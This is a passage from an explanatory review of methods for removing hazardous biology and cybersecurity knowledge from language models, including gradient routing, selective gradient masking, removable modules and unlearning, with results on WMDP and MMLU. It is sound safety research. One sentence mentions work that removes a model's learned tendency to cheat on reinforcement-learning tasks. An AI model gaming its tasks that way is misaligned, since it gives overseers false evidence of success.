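Next, they trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. This concentrated the wanted task in fewer neurons and erased the unwanted task, and no amount of pruning restored any of the unwanted task.

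This experiment shows real entanglement, but it is weak evidence for the pessimistic view. The two tasks had nothing in common, so the overlap came from the way the network happened to learn them, and a simple change in training removed it. The experiment also leaves open the harder problem of removing an advanced skill while preserving the simpler skills it builds on. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) likewise defers the problem of removing one skill while retaining a highly dependent one to future work.

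Language models appear to spread their skills widely too. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python code. After some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. They found no distinct set of Python neurons, but their pruning method was simple, and a better method might find one. They also didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so we can't conclude much about unlearning from this result.

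Recent papers strongly assert that dangerous and useful knowledge are stored together. According to *Safin-1.5* (2026), hazardous and general knowledge occupy the same parameters, so more thorough removal does more damage to general ability. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways. Yet both papers propose ways of separating the two, so they evidently treat the overlap as a problem that engineering can reduce. *Safin-1.5* uses a technique from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which moves hazardous knowledge into added parts of the network that the developer can leave out of the public version.

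### Limits on facts and limits on skills

The case for inseparability is stronger for skills than for facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues edited language models by removing the weight components that have little effect on average error. The edited models got worse at recalling facts, but they could still reason logically and answer questions when given the relevant text. Recall and reasoning therefore seem to rely on partly different structures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything in a network depends on everything else.

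The edit also damaged arithmetic, so facts and skills aren't completely separate. It affected factual recall in general, which is much easier than removing only the dangerous facts.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attempts that finer separation by targeting only the representations specific to the unwanted facts. It reports about 30 times less disruption than earlier methods when removing facts from the WMDP test. But making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean removing orders of magnitude more facts, and according to the paper, a model's tendencies will probably be harder to remove than its knowledge.

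A model can also lose access to hazardous knowledge with little apparent loss of general knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing. Its average on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by less than one percentage point. However, the method redirects the model's internal activity without changing its weights, so the weights still contain the knowledge. The model's computer science score could also have fallen much more than its MMLU average.

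Together, these results undermine the strongest form of the view, in which every specialised detail is inseparable from general knowledge. A weaker form survives: a developer can't delete a fact for dangerous uses while keeping it for useful ones, and can't rely on deletion to block an ability that the model can easily work out from what it still knows. Much other specialised knowledge shares foundations with useful knowledge without being implied by it. Separating that knowledge could still be difficult, because many weak links can constrain a change as much as one strong link, as the breeders' equations show.

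Michaud and colleagues are uncertain whether a model's skills can be separated. Developers should be able to keep some skills and discard others if a model's general ability is a large collection of task-specific mechanisms. But if that ability comes from a single algorithm, developers may be unable to build a narrow model as strong as a general one, and removing a skill such as hacking might require making the model worse at reasoning about anything.

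The clearest evidence against the view that dangerous and useful knowledge cannot be separated would be a highly capable model that lacked a dangerous ability, kept the adjacent knowledge, and couldn't work the ability out from what it still knew. The model would have to be good at reasoning, because a weak model's failure to rebuild an ability is little evidence that a strong one would fail. It would also have to be tested on whole tasks as well as isolated facts. Models trained on filtered text are the best candidates because unlearning hasn't damaged them. If even these models lost adjacent knowledge in proportion to the danger removed, and so did models altered by very different methods, the cause would more likely be entanglement in the subject itself than flaws in the removal methods.

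## The view that training creates the overlap and can reduce it

Virology and general biology may share weights in a network only because ordinary training does nothing to keep subjects apart. If so, a developer could make the dangerous knowledge easier to remove by training the network differently. Michaud and colleagues found results consistent with this idea in small networks, where adding a penalty during further training separated two tasks that had overlapped.

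This view is about entanglement in the network, and it is compatible with some facts having both good and bad uses. Its supporters need to show that a developer can control where a network stores knowledge of a subject, and that the separation is worth the lost performance and extra computing.

### Scoping a model to its job

The idea goes back to arguments for *scoping*, or limiting a model to the knowledge its intended use requires. Around 2023, advocates of scoping were reacting to a series of experiments in which safety training proved easy to undo. They reasoned that a model that never acquired an ability can't misuse it, even in situations its developer didn't foresee.

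A developer can scope a model by listing what it should know or what it shouldn't. A list of permitted knowledge guards against more of the dangers the developer didn't foresee, but it hardly suits a general-purpose assistant, so the methods below start from a list of unwanted subjects. One of the early objections to scoping was that a model that knows nothing about manipulation may not notice when someone is manipulating it.

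### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose where a network learns something. The developer labels some of the training data and assigns each label a region of the network. The whole network still helps make each prediction, but outside the assigned region, the developer blocks or weakens the learning signal from the labeled data. After training, the developer can delete that region.

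They first tried this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers and reconstructed the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that encouraged the halves to specialise. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Digits normally share many features, and an ordinary network trained on half of them can reconstruct the rest quite well. The sharing therefore resulted from ordinary training, and a different training procedure could change it.

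Routing also affected unlabeled data. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one number in the model's representations. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

A test on virology gave less clear results. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small region in eight layers. Deleting the region raised the model's error by 1.69 on biology papers from the WMDP forget set and by 1.94 on general web text, so the initial damage was not targeted. A little further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. When the researchers tested how easily the model could relearn the subject, its error was still 0.18 above the original on the biology papers, compared with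 0.03 on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the model had lost more than those words. But the routed tokens included "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine", so one would expect collateral damage to ordinary biology, which the experiment didn't measure separately.

### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Selective gradient masking is a stricter version of gradient routing. Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, which carry information between tokens, and *hidden units*, which process each token separately. Before training, Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of each layer's heads and units for the subject they want to remove. In their biology experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units per layer.

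They then divide the training text into three groups and treat each one differently:

| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labeled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

With plain gradient descent, the update from a labeled passage $x$ would be

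$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\mathbf{m}(x)\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the error on the passage, and $\mathbf{m}(x)$ contains a 1 for each weight the passage may change and a 0 for every other weight. The symbol $\odot$ means that matching entries are multiplied. Training on the confidently labeled harmless text, with the reserved weights switched off, teaches the rest of the network to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

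The original gradient routing blocks the learning signal as it passes back through the network's activations. This distorts the updates to other weights and lets some of the target text change weights outside the reserved region. Masking the weight updates directly avoids both problems.

Labeled biology articles never change the weights that remain in the finished model. In terms of the neural tangent kernel, masking removes only one direction of influence, because training on history still changes weights that the network uses to predict biology. For labeled text, the outcome therefore resembles data filtering. The two methods differ mainly in how they handle unlabeled biology text.

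### Why unlabeled text gathers in the reserved weights

Some text on the target subject will always go unlabeled, because classifiers make mistakes and an article about a hospital may include a paragraph on cell biology. Cloud and colleagues noticed that when they route part of the relevant data to one region of a model, what the model learns from the rest tends to end up there too, an effect they call *absorption*.

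They explain it as follows. Suppose labeled articles have already taught the reserved weights a lot about enzymes. Those weights then help predict an unlabeled passage about enzymes, so the error is smaller than it would otherwise be. A smaller error produces smaller updates, so the rest of the network learns less about enzymes from the passage. These updates may also strengthen the enzyme features in the reserved weights, which then absorb even more of the next passage.

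Cloud and colleagues found no absorption with DEMix, which supports this explanation. DEMix also gives each subject its own part of the network, but it activates only one subject's part at a time, so the part reserved for the target subject can't help with unlabeled passages.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish. They switched off all masking and measured how strongly new stories would change each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories would mainly change the reserved weights, and English stories would mainly change the others. However, the two languages would change the unreserved weights by similar amounts, with English only slightly ahead. The size of the updates therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights,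 and Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues trained the bilingual model, which had 64 million weights, on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide some of the Spanish labels and measure the effect on filtering and masking. Filtering quickly became less effective as they hid more labels, since every missed story went into ordinary training, but masking lost much less of its effectiveness.

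They measured the difference as *leakage*, defined as

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same error}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but was no better at Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

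Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, and at the largest size it stayed below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. Every model had 64 reserved hidden units per layer, so the reserved share was smaller in larger models. But larger models also trained on more text, so it is hard to say whether the added weights or the added text reduced the leakage.

But the masked model was worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabeled, its English error was about the same as that of a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues also varied how often harmless text was wrongly labeled as Spanish. Masking usually left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did, but it removed more Spanish unless all the Spanish was labeled. Its advantage was greatest when 40% to 80% of the Spanish was labeled.

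These are favourable conditions. English and Spanish have mostly different words, so a network can easily distinguish them. The labels to hide were also chosen at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the most atypical documents. Those might also be the documents that the reserved weights absorb least well.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The Wikipedia experiment is closer to the real problem of removing dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, which contain a lot of biology. They trained all the models with the same amount of compute.

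Differences in error are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into computing. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve, $\ell=\alpha C^{-\beta}$, relating error $\ell$ to the amount of computing $C$. Inverting the curve gives the computing an ordinary model would need to reach a given error. The *compute penalty* is the shortfall from the full budget $C_0$:

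$$1-\frac{1}{C_0}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have done as well with 62% of the computing.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on other subjects because the training time saved on biology went to more text about history, geography and other topics. Masking made the model slightly worse on those subjects. Shilov and colleagues give the penalty as 5% in one part of their paper and 6% in another.

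Masking removed the most biology knowledge, and the damage was spread across biology text rather than confined to a few words. Restoring that knowledge took about seven times as much biology text as after representation misdirection, and about as much as after strict filtering. An experiment that removed military topics instead of biology produced similar trade-offs.

Whether masking beat filtering depends on which models are compared. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that, for any given error on adjacent subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but that comparison includes filtered models partway through training. A developer with a fixed budget would probably compare finished models, and the finished weak-filter model had already lost most of its ability in biology at a penalty of only 7% on adjacent subjects. Masking removed more, but its penalty was more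 than five times as large.

Absorption may have caused much of that extra damage. Most articles on medicine and chemistry were unlabeled, so the network could use the biology weights when learning from them. This helps when an article contains biology the developer wants to remove. But it can also draw in medical knowledge that merely resembles biology, much as "California" drew in "Oregon". The model then loses that knowledge when the developer deletes the weights.

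Some loss may be unavoidable even with perfect separation in the network. The weak filter removed only biology articles and still made the model worse at adjacent subjects, presumably because training on biology text helps a model predict text about medicine.

Strict separation also made the model bad at biology before deletion of the reserved weights. Its biology penalty was already 85%, which would make it a poor assistant for approved biologists. A looser version reserved more hidden units and let biology text change some shared weights. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. Because both the number of units and the amount of sharing changed, the experiment can't separate their effects, but it suggests that a developer has to trade cleaner removal against a better full-access model.

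### Larger models and finer divisions

Later work has tested the idea on more realistic subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained their main model, which had 800 million weights, on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. After a single training run, the developer could turn each module on or off, giving 16 possible configurations.

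Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering, which leaves the relevant text out of training, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. When half of the training data had no labels, the model with its modules deleted did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Deleting modules therefore again worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When all the labels were available, though, adding small trainable components to an already filtered model worked about as well, so a developer with good labels may not need gradient routing.

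Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the modules continued to perform about as well as filtering, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened. They think this is because a small model's progress on virology text mostly comes from learning ordinary English, while a larger model learns more that is specific to virology. But the gap is measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which matters more to someone worried about misuse.

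In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tried to divide knowledge much more finely. They object that giving each source its own weights doesn't scale to millions of sources. They trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article used the same 500 hidden units, plus 100 chosen at random for that article from a pool of 8,000 others. Facts found in only one article tended to be stored in the units chosen for that article, while facts repeated across articles tended to be stored in the shared ones.

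Switching off an article's units removed most of the facts found only in that article and preserved the facts it shared with others. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. When gradient ascent and negative preference optimization were applied to an ordinary model, they damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. This is some of the best evidence that training can reduce collateral damage, because it directly measures the effect on closely related knowledge.

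The design suits copyright and privacy requests better than dangerous subjects. If each paper counts as a separate source, a hazardous technique described in many papers would be shared knowledge, which the model is built to keep. A developer could group the papers into one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, but would need to know in advance which papers belong together.

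### Size, foresight and labels

The largest models in these tests of knowledge removal are small, and researchers measured most of the results by prediction error. The Wikipedia models were too weak for Shilov and colleagues to get meaningful scores on WMDP. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a form of routing on models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, but they were removing a tendency to cheat on tasks, so their results give little evidence about removing knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company hasn't applied removable modules to any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

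Even a modest penalty would be expensive for a very large model. If the 5% figure held, the developer would have to spend roughly 5% more on training to make up for it, and would also have to pay for labeling the text and for a more complicated training process. Removable modules could still save money for a developer who wanted several versions of a model, since filtering requires a separate training run for each one.

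The developer also has to choose the subjects before training starts. If a new danger is discovered after training, there are no reserved weights to delete, so the developer has to either retrain the model or use unlearning. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling requests that don't match a predefined source is an open problem. This is a serious weakness for safety, because one of the original attractions of scoping was protection against dangers that nobody had anticipated.

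A broad topic label is also a poor proxy for a dangerous skill. Shilov and colleagues removed nearly all of biology, but a developer would want to remove a small part of virology and keep the rest. Such fine-grained labels are harder to produce, and the passages to remove would resemble the passages to keep much more than biology resembles history. Absorption would then be more likely to capture knowledge the developer wanted to keep. A user could also supply the missing facts in a prompt.

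Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and argue only that routing could remove more for the same harm. Roland and colleagues likewise think that virology may be too closely tied to general biology for any method to separate them cleanly. Their virology module doesn't show whether the two can be separated, because they compared it with general text as a whole, and a loss confined to ordinary biology would hardly affect the average across that text.

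## The view that crude methods cause most of the damage

According to the last of the three views, most of the damage comes from the unlearning method. Developers make a model forget one thing by changing weights that many of its other capabilities depend on, but a more careful change to the same model might leave most of those capabilities intact. If so, developers could avoid large losses by targeting their updates better, without having to train models differently.

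Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that crude methods cause most of the damage. They think ordinary unlearning targets representations that are too general. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. The model could become less likely to answer "Paris" because it has lost that fact, because it no longer knows what a capital is, or because it no longer expects an answer after the word "is". Gradient ascent pushes the model toward all three changes at once.

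In a small Llama model, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France had 84% as strong an effect on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The effect on unrelated facts about salt and diamonds was 10% or less. When the Paris fact was stated in other languages, the effect was only 54% as strong in German and 4% in Portuguese. The update was both too broad and too narrow because it followed the wording of the sentence more than its meaning.

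### Why similar sentences get similar updates

For a single token, the update to one layer's weights is the product of two lists of numbers. One list, $\mathbf{a}$, is the activity entering the layer. The other, $\mathbf{g}$, is how steeply the error changes with each of the layer's outputs. The overlap between the updates for two facts is then

$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\cos(\mathbf{a}_1,\mathbf{a}_2)\,\cos(\mathbf{g}_1,\mathbf{g}_2)$$

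Two sentences about capitals produce very similar activity just before the answer, and fairly similar gradients. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for both the activity and the gradients, it is 0.81 for the resulting updates, so a step that removes one fact will also do a lot of damage to the other. Most of this similarity comes from grammar and general concepts, which the developer doesn't want to change. If a method could remove the shared part, the updates would overlap less and the damage should shrink.

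### Avoidable and remaining damage

Any method can reduce damage by forgetting less. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, tried to make a model forget a set of BBC news articles. Plain gradient ascent reduced the model's score on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep from 55.2 to 0. With their additions to the method, the model scored 52.1. But it also scored 64.4 on questions about the articles it was supposed to forget, compared with 63.9 before unlearning, so the new method had protected the model by leaving the knowledge in place.

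A fair comparison therefore needs methods that produce about the same amount of forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) makes this comparison on the model Zephyr-7B, tuning each of four methods until the model scored close to 25% on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, the score expected from guessing. The MMLU scores were then 54.2%, 54.0%, 53.5% and 41.4%. At least 12.8 percentage points of the worst method's damage were avoidable, since another method produced as much forgetting without it. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap.

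The damage that remains under the best method is only an upper limit on the unavoidable damage, because a better method could lower it. Similar scores across several methods, like those of the top three here, don't prove that the remaining damage is unavoidable, since the methods may share a flaw. Proving that some damage is unavoidable takes a different kind of evidence, such as Chen and colleagues' theorem for a single unlearning step.

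### Removing what the facts have in common

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, tries to strip out the shared part directly. It calculates the average activity across the forget text and the directions in which the activity varies most, known as principal components. It then removes all of these from each token's activity before calculating the update:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}}=\mathbf{a}'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

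Here $\mathbf{a}'$ is the activity without its component along the average, and $\mathbf{p}_1$ to $\mathbf{p}_k$ are the principal components. CIR treats the gradients the same way. The assumption is that whatever many sentences share isn't specific to any one fact. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activity and 36 from the gradients, but any number from 12 to 48 worked about equally well.

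The experiments tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP that were held out during development. The forget set contained three short sentences for each question, and the retain set was web text about biology or computing. They compared CIR with gradient ascent plus a retain term, and with Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's representations of the forget text away from their original directions.

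The reported 30-fold reduction in disruption is less impressive than it sounds, because it is the ratio of two limits that Sondej and Yang set. They stopped CIR when the model's error on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, but let the other methods continue until it had risen by 3%. Their more informative result is that none of the older methods, when held to the 0.1% limit, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one percentage point.

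The figures for forgetting are also unstable. They measure how far accuracy stayed down after the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. For biology, the paper's results give CIR an 80-fold advantage over the best older method, while its abstract and the conference version give 30-fold. For cybersecurity, the paper gives 30-fold and the conference version 6-fold. Such ratios vary widely when the denominator is near zero. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so an 80-fold advantage means the older method's lasting effect was at most 1.25 points.

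A smaller experiment isolates the effect of removing common directions. Sondej and Yang limited every version to a 0.5% rise in WikiText error, with no retain training, and measured accuracy on cybersecurity questions after the same attempt to restore the knowledge. Accuracy was 57.2% with Circuit Breakers. Removing the common directions lowered it to 43.7%, and a new objective lowered it further to 37.4%. However, these figures come from the range of layers where removing the common directions helped most, out of five ranges tested. In the other four, it lowered accuracy by only about 4 to 6 points.

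So CIR probably allows more forgetting for the same rise in general error, at least on this model. It is less clear whether it spares ordinary biology, because WikiText error was used both to decide when to stop and to measure the damage. If WikiText had the same share of biology as English Wikipedia, about 3.7%, and all the damage fell on biology, a 0.1% rise in average error could mean a rise of about 2.7% in the error on biology.

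### Protecting harmless requests about the same subject

Another approach is to find the directions in which retained representations lie and forbid any update that acts on them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* sets out the mathematics. Let $N$ be the projection onto the directions that retained text hardly uses. If the developer replaces an update $\Delta$ with $\Delta N$, retained representations barely change. The effect on a forget representation $\mathbf{h}_f$ becomes

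$$(\Delta N)\,\mathbf{h}_f=\Delta\,(N\mathbf{h}_f)$$

The update can act only on $N\mathbf{h}_f$, the part of the forget representation that retained text doesn't use. If that part is zero, no permitted update can change the representation. The same limit applies in conditional evolvability, where a breeder can change a trait only through the variation that the protected traits don't account for.

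The outcome depends on which text the developer protects. Protecting general web text may not preserve harmless knowledge about a dangerous subject. Niccolò Ronchetti's *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* therefore uses ConceptGuard's pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The method finds the directions that account for 95% of the activity on 2,076 harmless requests and blocks changes along them. It then applies gradient ascent to 800 cybersecurity passages from the WMDP forget set, training a small add-on to the attention weights in the last quarter of the layers.

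Ronchetti argues that this leaves plenty of room to forget, because a sample of 100 harmless requests used only 8% of the available dimensions in the layers the method edits. But the share grows with the sample size. Elsewhere in the network, it rose from 4% with 10 requests to 26.6% with 500. Free dimensions are also useful only if the hazardous knowledge extends into them.

The results on four small models suggest that it often doesn't, or that the method fails to reach it:

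| Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Three of the models showed almost no forgetting on the test. Granite did forget, but its MMLU score fell by twice as many points as its WMDP score. Protecting more directions reduced both the damage and the forgetting. Ronchetti also tried a version that edits the weights in one step. Across both versions and three levels of protection, Granite lost between 1.6 and 2.0 points on MMLU for every point on WMDP, so changing the level of protection mostly moved the model along the same trade-off. When the two versions forgot nearly the same amount, with WMDP scores of 28.5% and 28.7%, the one-step version scored 2.6 points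 higher on MMLU, so at least a little of the damage was avoidable.

The method did better at changing how models respond to requests. Qwen complied with 22.5% of harmful requests before unlearning and 3.9% afterwards, while still complying with every harmless one. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the underlying facts in place. The score for harmless requests is easy to misread because it counts any response, right or wrong. Granite still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after losing 20 points on MMLU.

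It isn't clear that the protection helped Qwen either, because a control without it also complied with harmless requests no less often than before. The experiments include no comparison with established methods such as RMU or negative preference optimization.

### Extra practice on nearby examples

If damage concentrates near the forgotten material, a developer can also focus more of the retain training there. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, do this as part of a reinforcement learning method, in which the model generates answers and receives rewards or penalties for them. They penalise only the tokens that reveal the unwanted fact, less than 10% of a typical answer, and train the model to be less certain at those points.

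To protect neighbouring facts, they rank the retained examples by how close their representations are to those of the forget set. The closest example gets a sampling weight of almost $1+\beta$, and the weight declines steadily to 1 at the edge of a chosen neighbourhood. In one of their main runs $\beta$ was 3, so the model trained on the closest example almost four times as often as on a distant one. They calculated the distances once, before training. In the part of the benchmark they checked, the distances changed by only 1.1% on average during training and their order hardly changed, so the initial measurement can remain useful even though unlearning changes the network.

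The tests use Llama-3-8B and facts about real people, such as an author's birthplace. Xu and colleagues added the sampling step last, so its effect can be seen separately. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. The retained questions are about neighbouring facts.

| Version | Score on forgotten facts | Score on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
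| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO, extra practice nearby | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, extra practice nearby | 22.6 | 71.1 |

With both PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, forgetting stayed about the same and scores on neighbouring facts recovered by about 6 points, so roughly a quarter of the damage was avoidable. The model's MMLU score barely moved from its original 63.3%, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed both the original damage and the improvement.

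However, extra practice made the model worse on one of the three tests averaged into the forget score. This test uses adversarial questions to draw out the forgotten facts. The model's score on it, where lower is better, rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 with GRPO. Part of the gain in retention may therefore have come from weaker forgetting.

Xu and colleagues also tested how sensitive their results were to the method's settings on four parts of the same benchmark, so the retention figures may be somewhat too high. On two other models, their full method produced more forgetting than its predecessor but slightly less retention. Those comparisons don't hold the amount of forgetting equal or isolate the effect of the sampling step, so they can't confirm that the gain repeats.

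### Pushing less on entangled examples

Liu and colleagues weight the forget examples instead. They measure the cosine $s$ between each forget example's representation and the average representation of the retain set, and calculate $e^{-s}$. They then convert these values into weights that add up to 1. With their middle setting, an example with a cosine of 0.1 gets about 1.6 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.9. They reason that a model that had never seen the more similar example would still do fairly well on it, so there is less to remove.

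They also try to keep the forgetting from going too far by adding a penalty. The penalty is based on another language model's estimates of how a model that had never seen the forget set would answer each question.

The main tests use TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Liu and colleagues trained two models on all the authors, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of some authors while keeping the rest. For comparison, they also trained models without the unwanted authors. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the model after removal and one of these comparison models, so a value near 1 means the test found no evidence of a difference.

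When they removed 1% of the authors from the smaller model, Phi-1.5, ordinary gradient ascent already had a forget quality of 0.99. At about the same level of forgetting, reweighting raised the score for retained knowledge from 0.415 to 0.422, a tenth of the way to the retrained model's 0.485. When the method included a retain term, reweighting lowered the score from 0.456 to 0.450.

The full method did much better on Llama-2-7B, where Liu and colleagues removed 5% of the authors. Compared with the baseline, negative preference optimization with a retain term, it raised forget quality from almost 0 to 0.96 and the score for retained knowledge from 0.59 to 0.62, about the same as the retrained model's. Because it was better at both forgetting and retaining, the comparison holds without matching the amount forgotten. But the improvement depends on tuning. Liu and colleagues searched over three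 reweighting settings, and with reweighting alone, forget quality ranged from 0.14 to 0.71.

The overlap between the answers to retained questions and the correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.79, still short of the retrained model's 0.98. The remaining damage was also avoidable in this case, because the retrained model shows that the same network can lack information about the unwanted authors and still answer the other questions almost perfectly. The unlearning method didn't find weights that achieve both. However, invented authors are an easy case, since almost none of a model's other knowledge depends on them.

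## How much harmless knowledge is lost in practice

The best-known figures on how much harmless knowledge is lost when hazardous knowledge is removed date from 2024, when Li and colleagues used representation misdirection (RMU) to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models. They tested each model before and after the removal. Random guessing would score 25% on every test in the table.

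| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU average | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
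| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

The models lost most of their ability on WMDP but only one or two points on the MMLU average, which was a large advance at the time. On Zephyr, an older method called SCRUB left the WMDP biology score at 43.8% and still lowered MMLU by 6.9 points. Another, LLMU, lowered MMLU by 13.4 points and the biology score by only 4.2. When Li and colleagues announced an earlier version of RMU, they wrote that it left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched".

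Scores fell much more in the subjects closest to the target. Zephyr's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell to almost exactly the level of guessing, and Yi's fell slightly below it. Counting only the points above guessing, Zephyr lost 97% of its score on this ordinary virology, compared with 84% on WMDP biology, which tests the hazardous knowledge Li and colleagues were trying to remove. It also lost half of its score in computer security, but only 11% in college biology.

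The MMLU average barely reflects these losses. If all 57 subjects counted equally, the drops in virology and computer security together would lower Zephyr's average by only 0.8 points. Individual subject scores are less reliable, though, because some subjects have only about 100 questions. Mixtral's three-point gain in computer science, for example, is probably noise.

Li and colleagues also removed three ordinary subjects from Zephyr, using textbooks as forget sets, and tested the model on a related subject each time. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%, but removing law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score from 34.6% to 29.2%, which erased more than half of the model's margin above guessing. The same method can therefore damage related subjects by very different amounts, depending on what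 it removes.

Researchers still often report a single MMLU figure for each model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, does so for two small models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. On both, its method leaves WMDP scores lower than RMU does and MMLU scores slightly higher. These results are consistent with less collateral damage, but also with the same loss of virology knowledge that Li and colleagues found.

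### Questions written to find the losses

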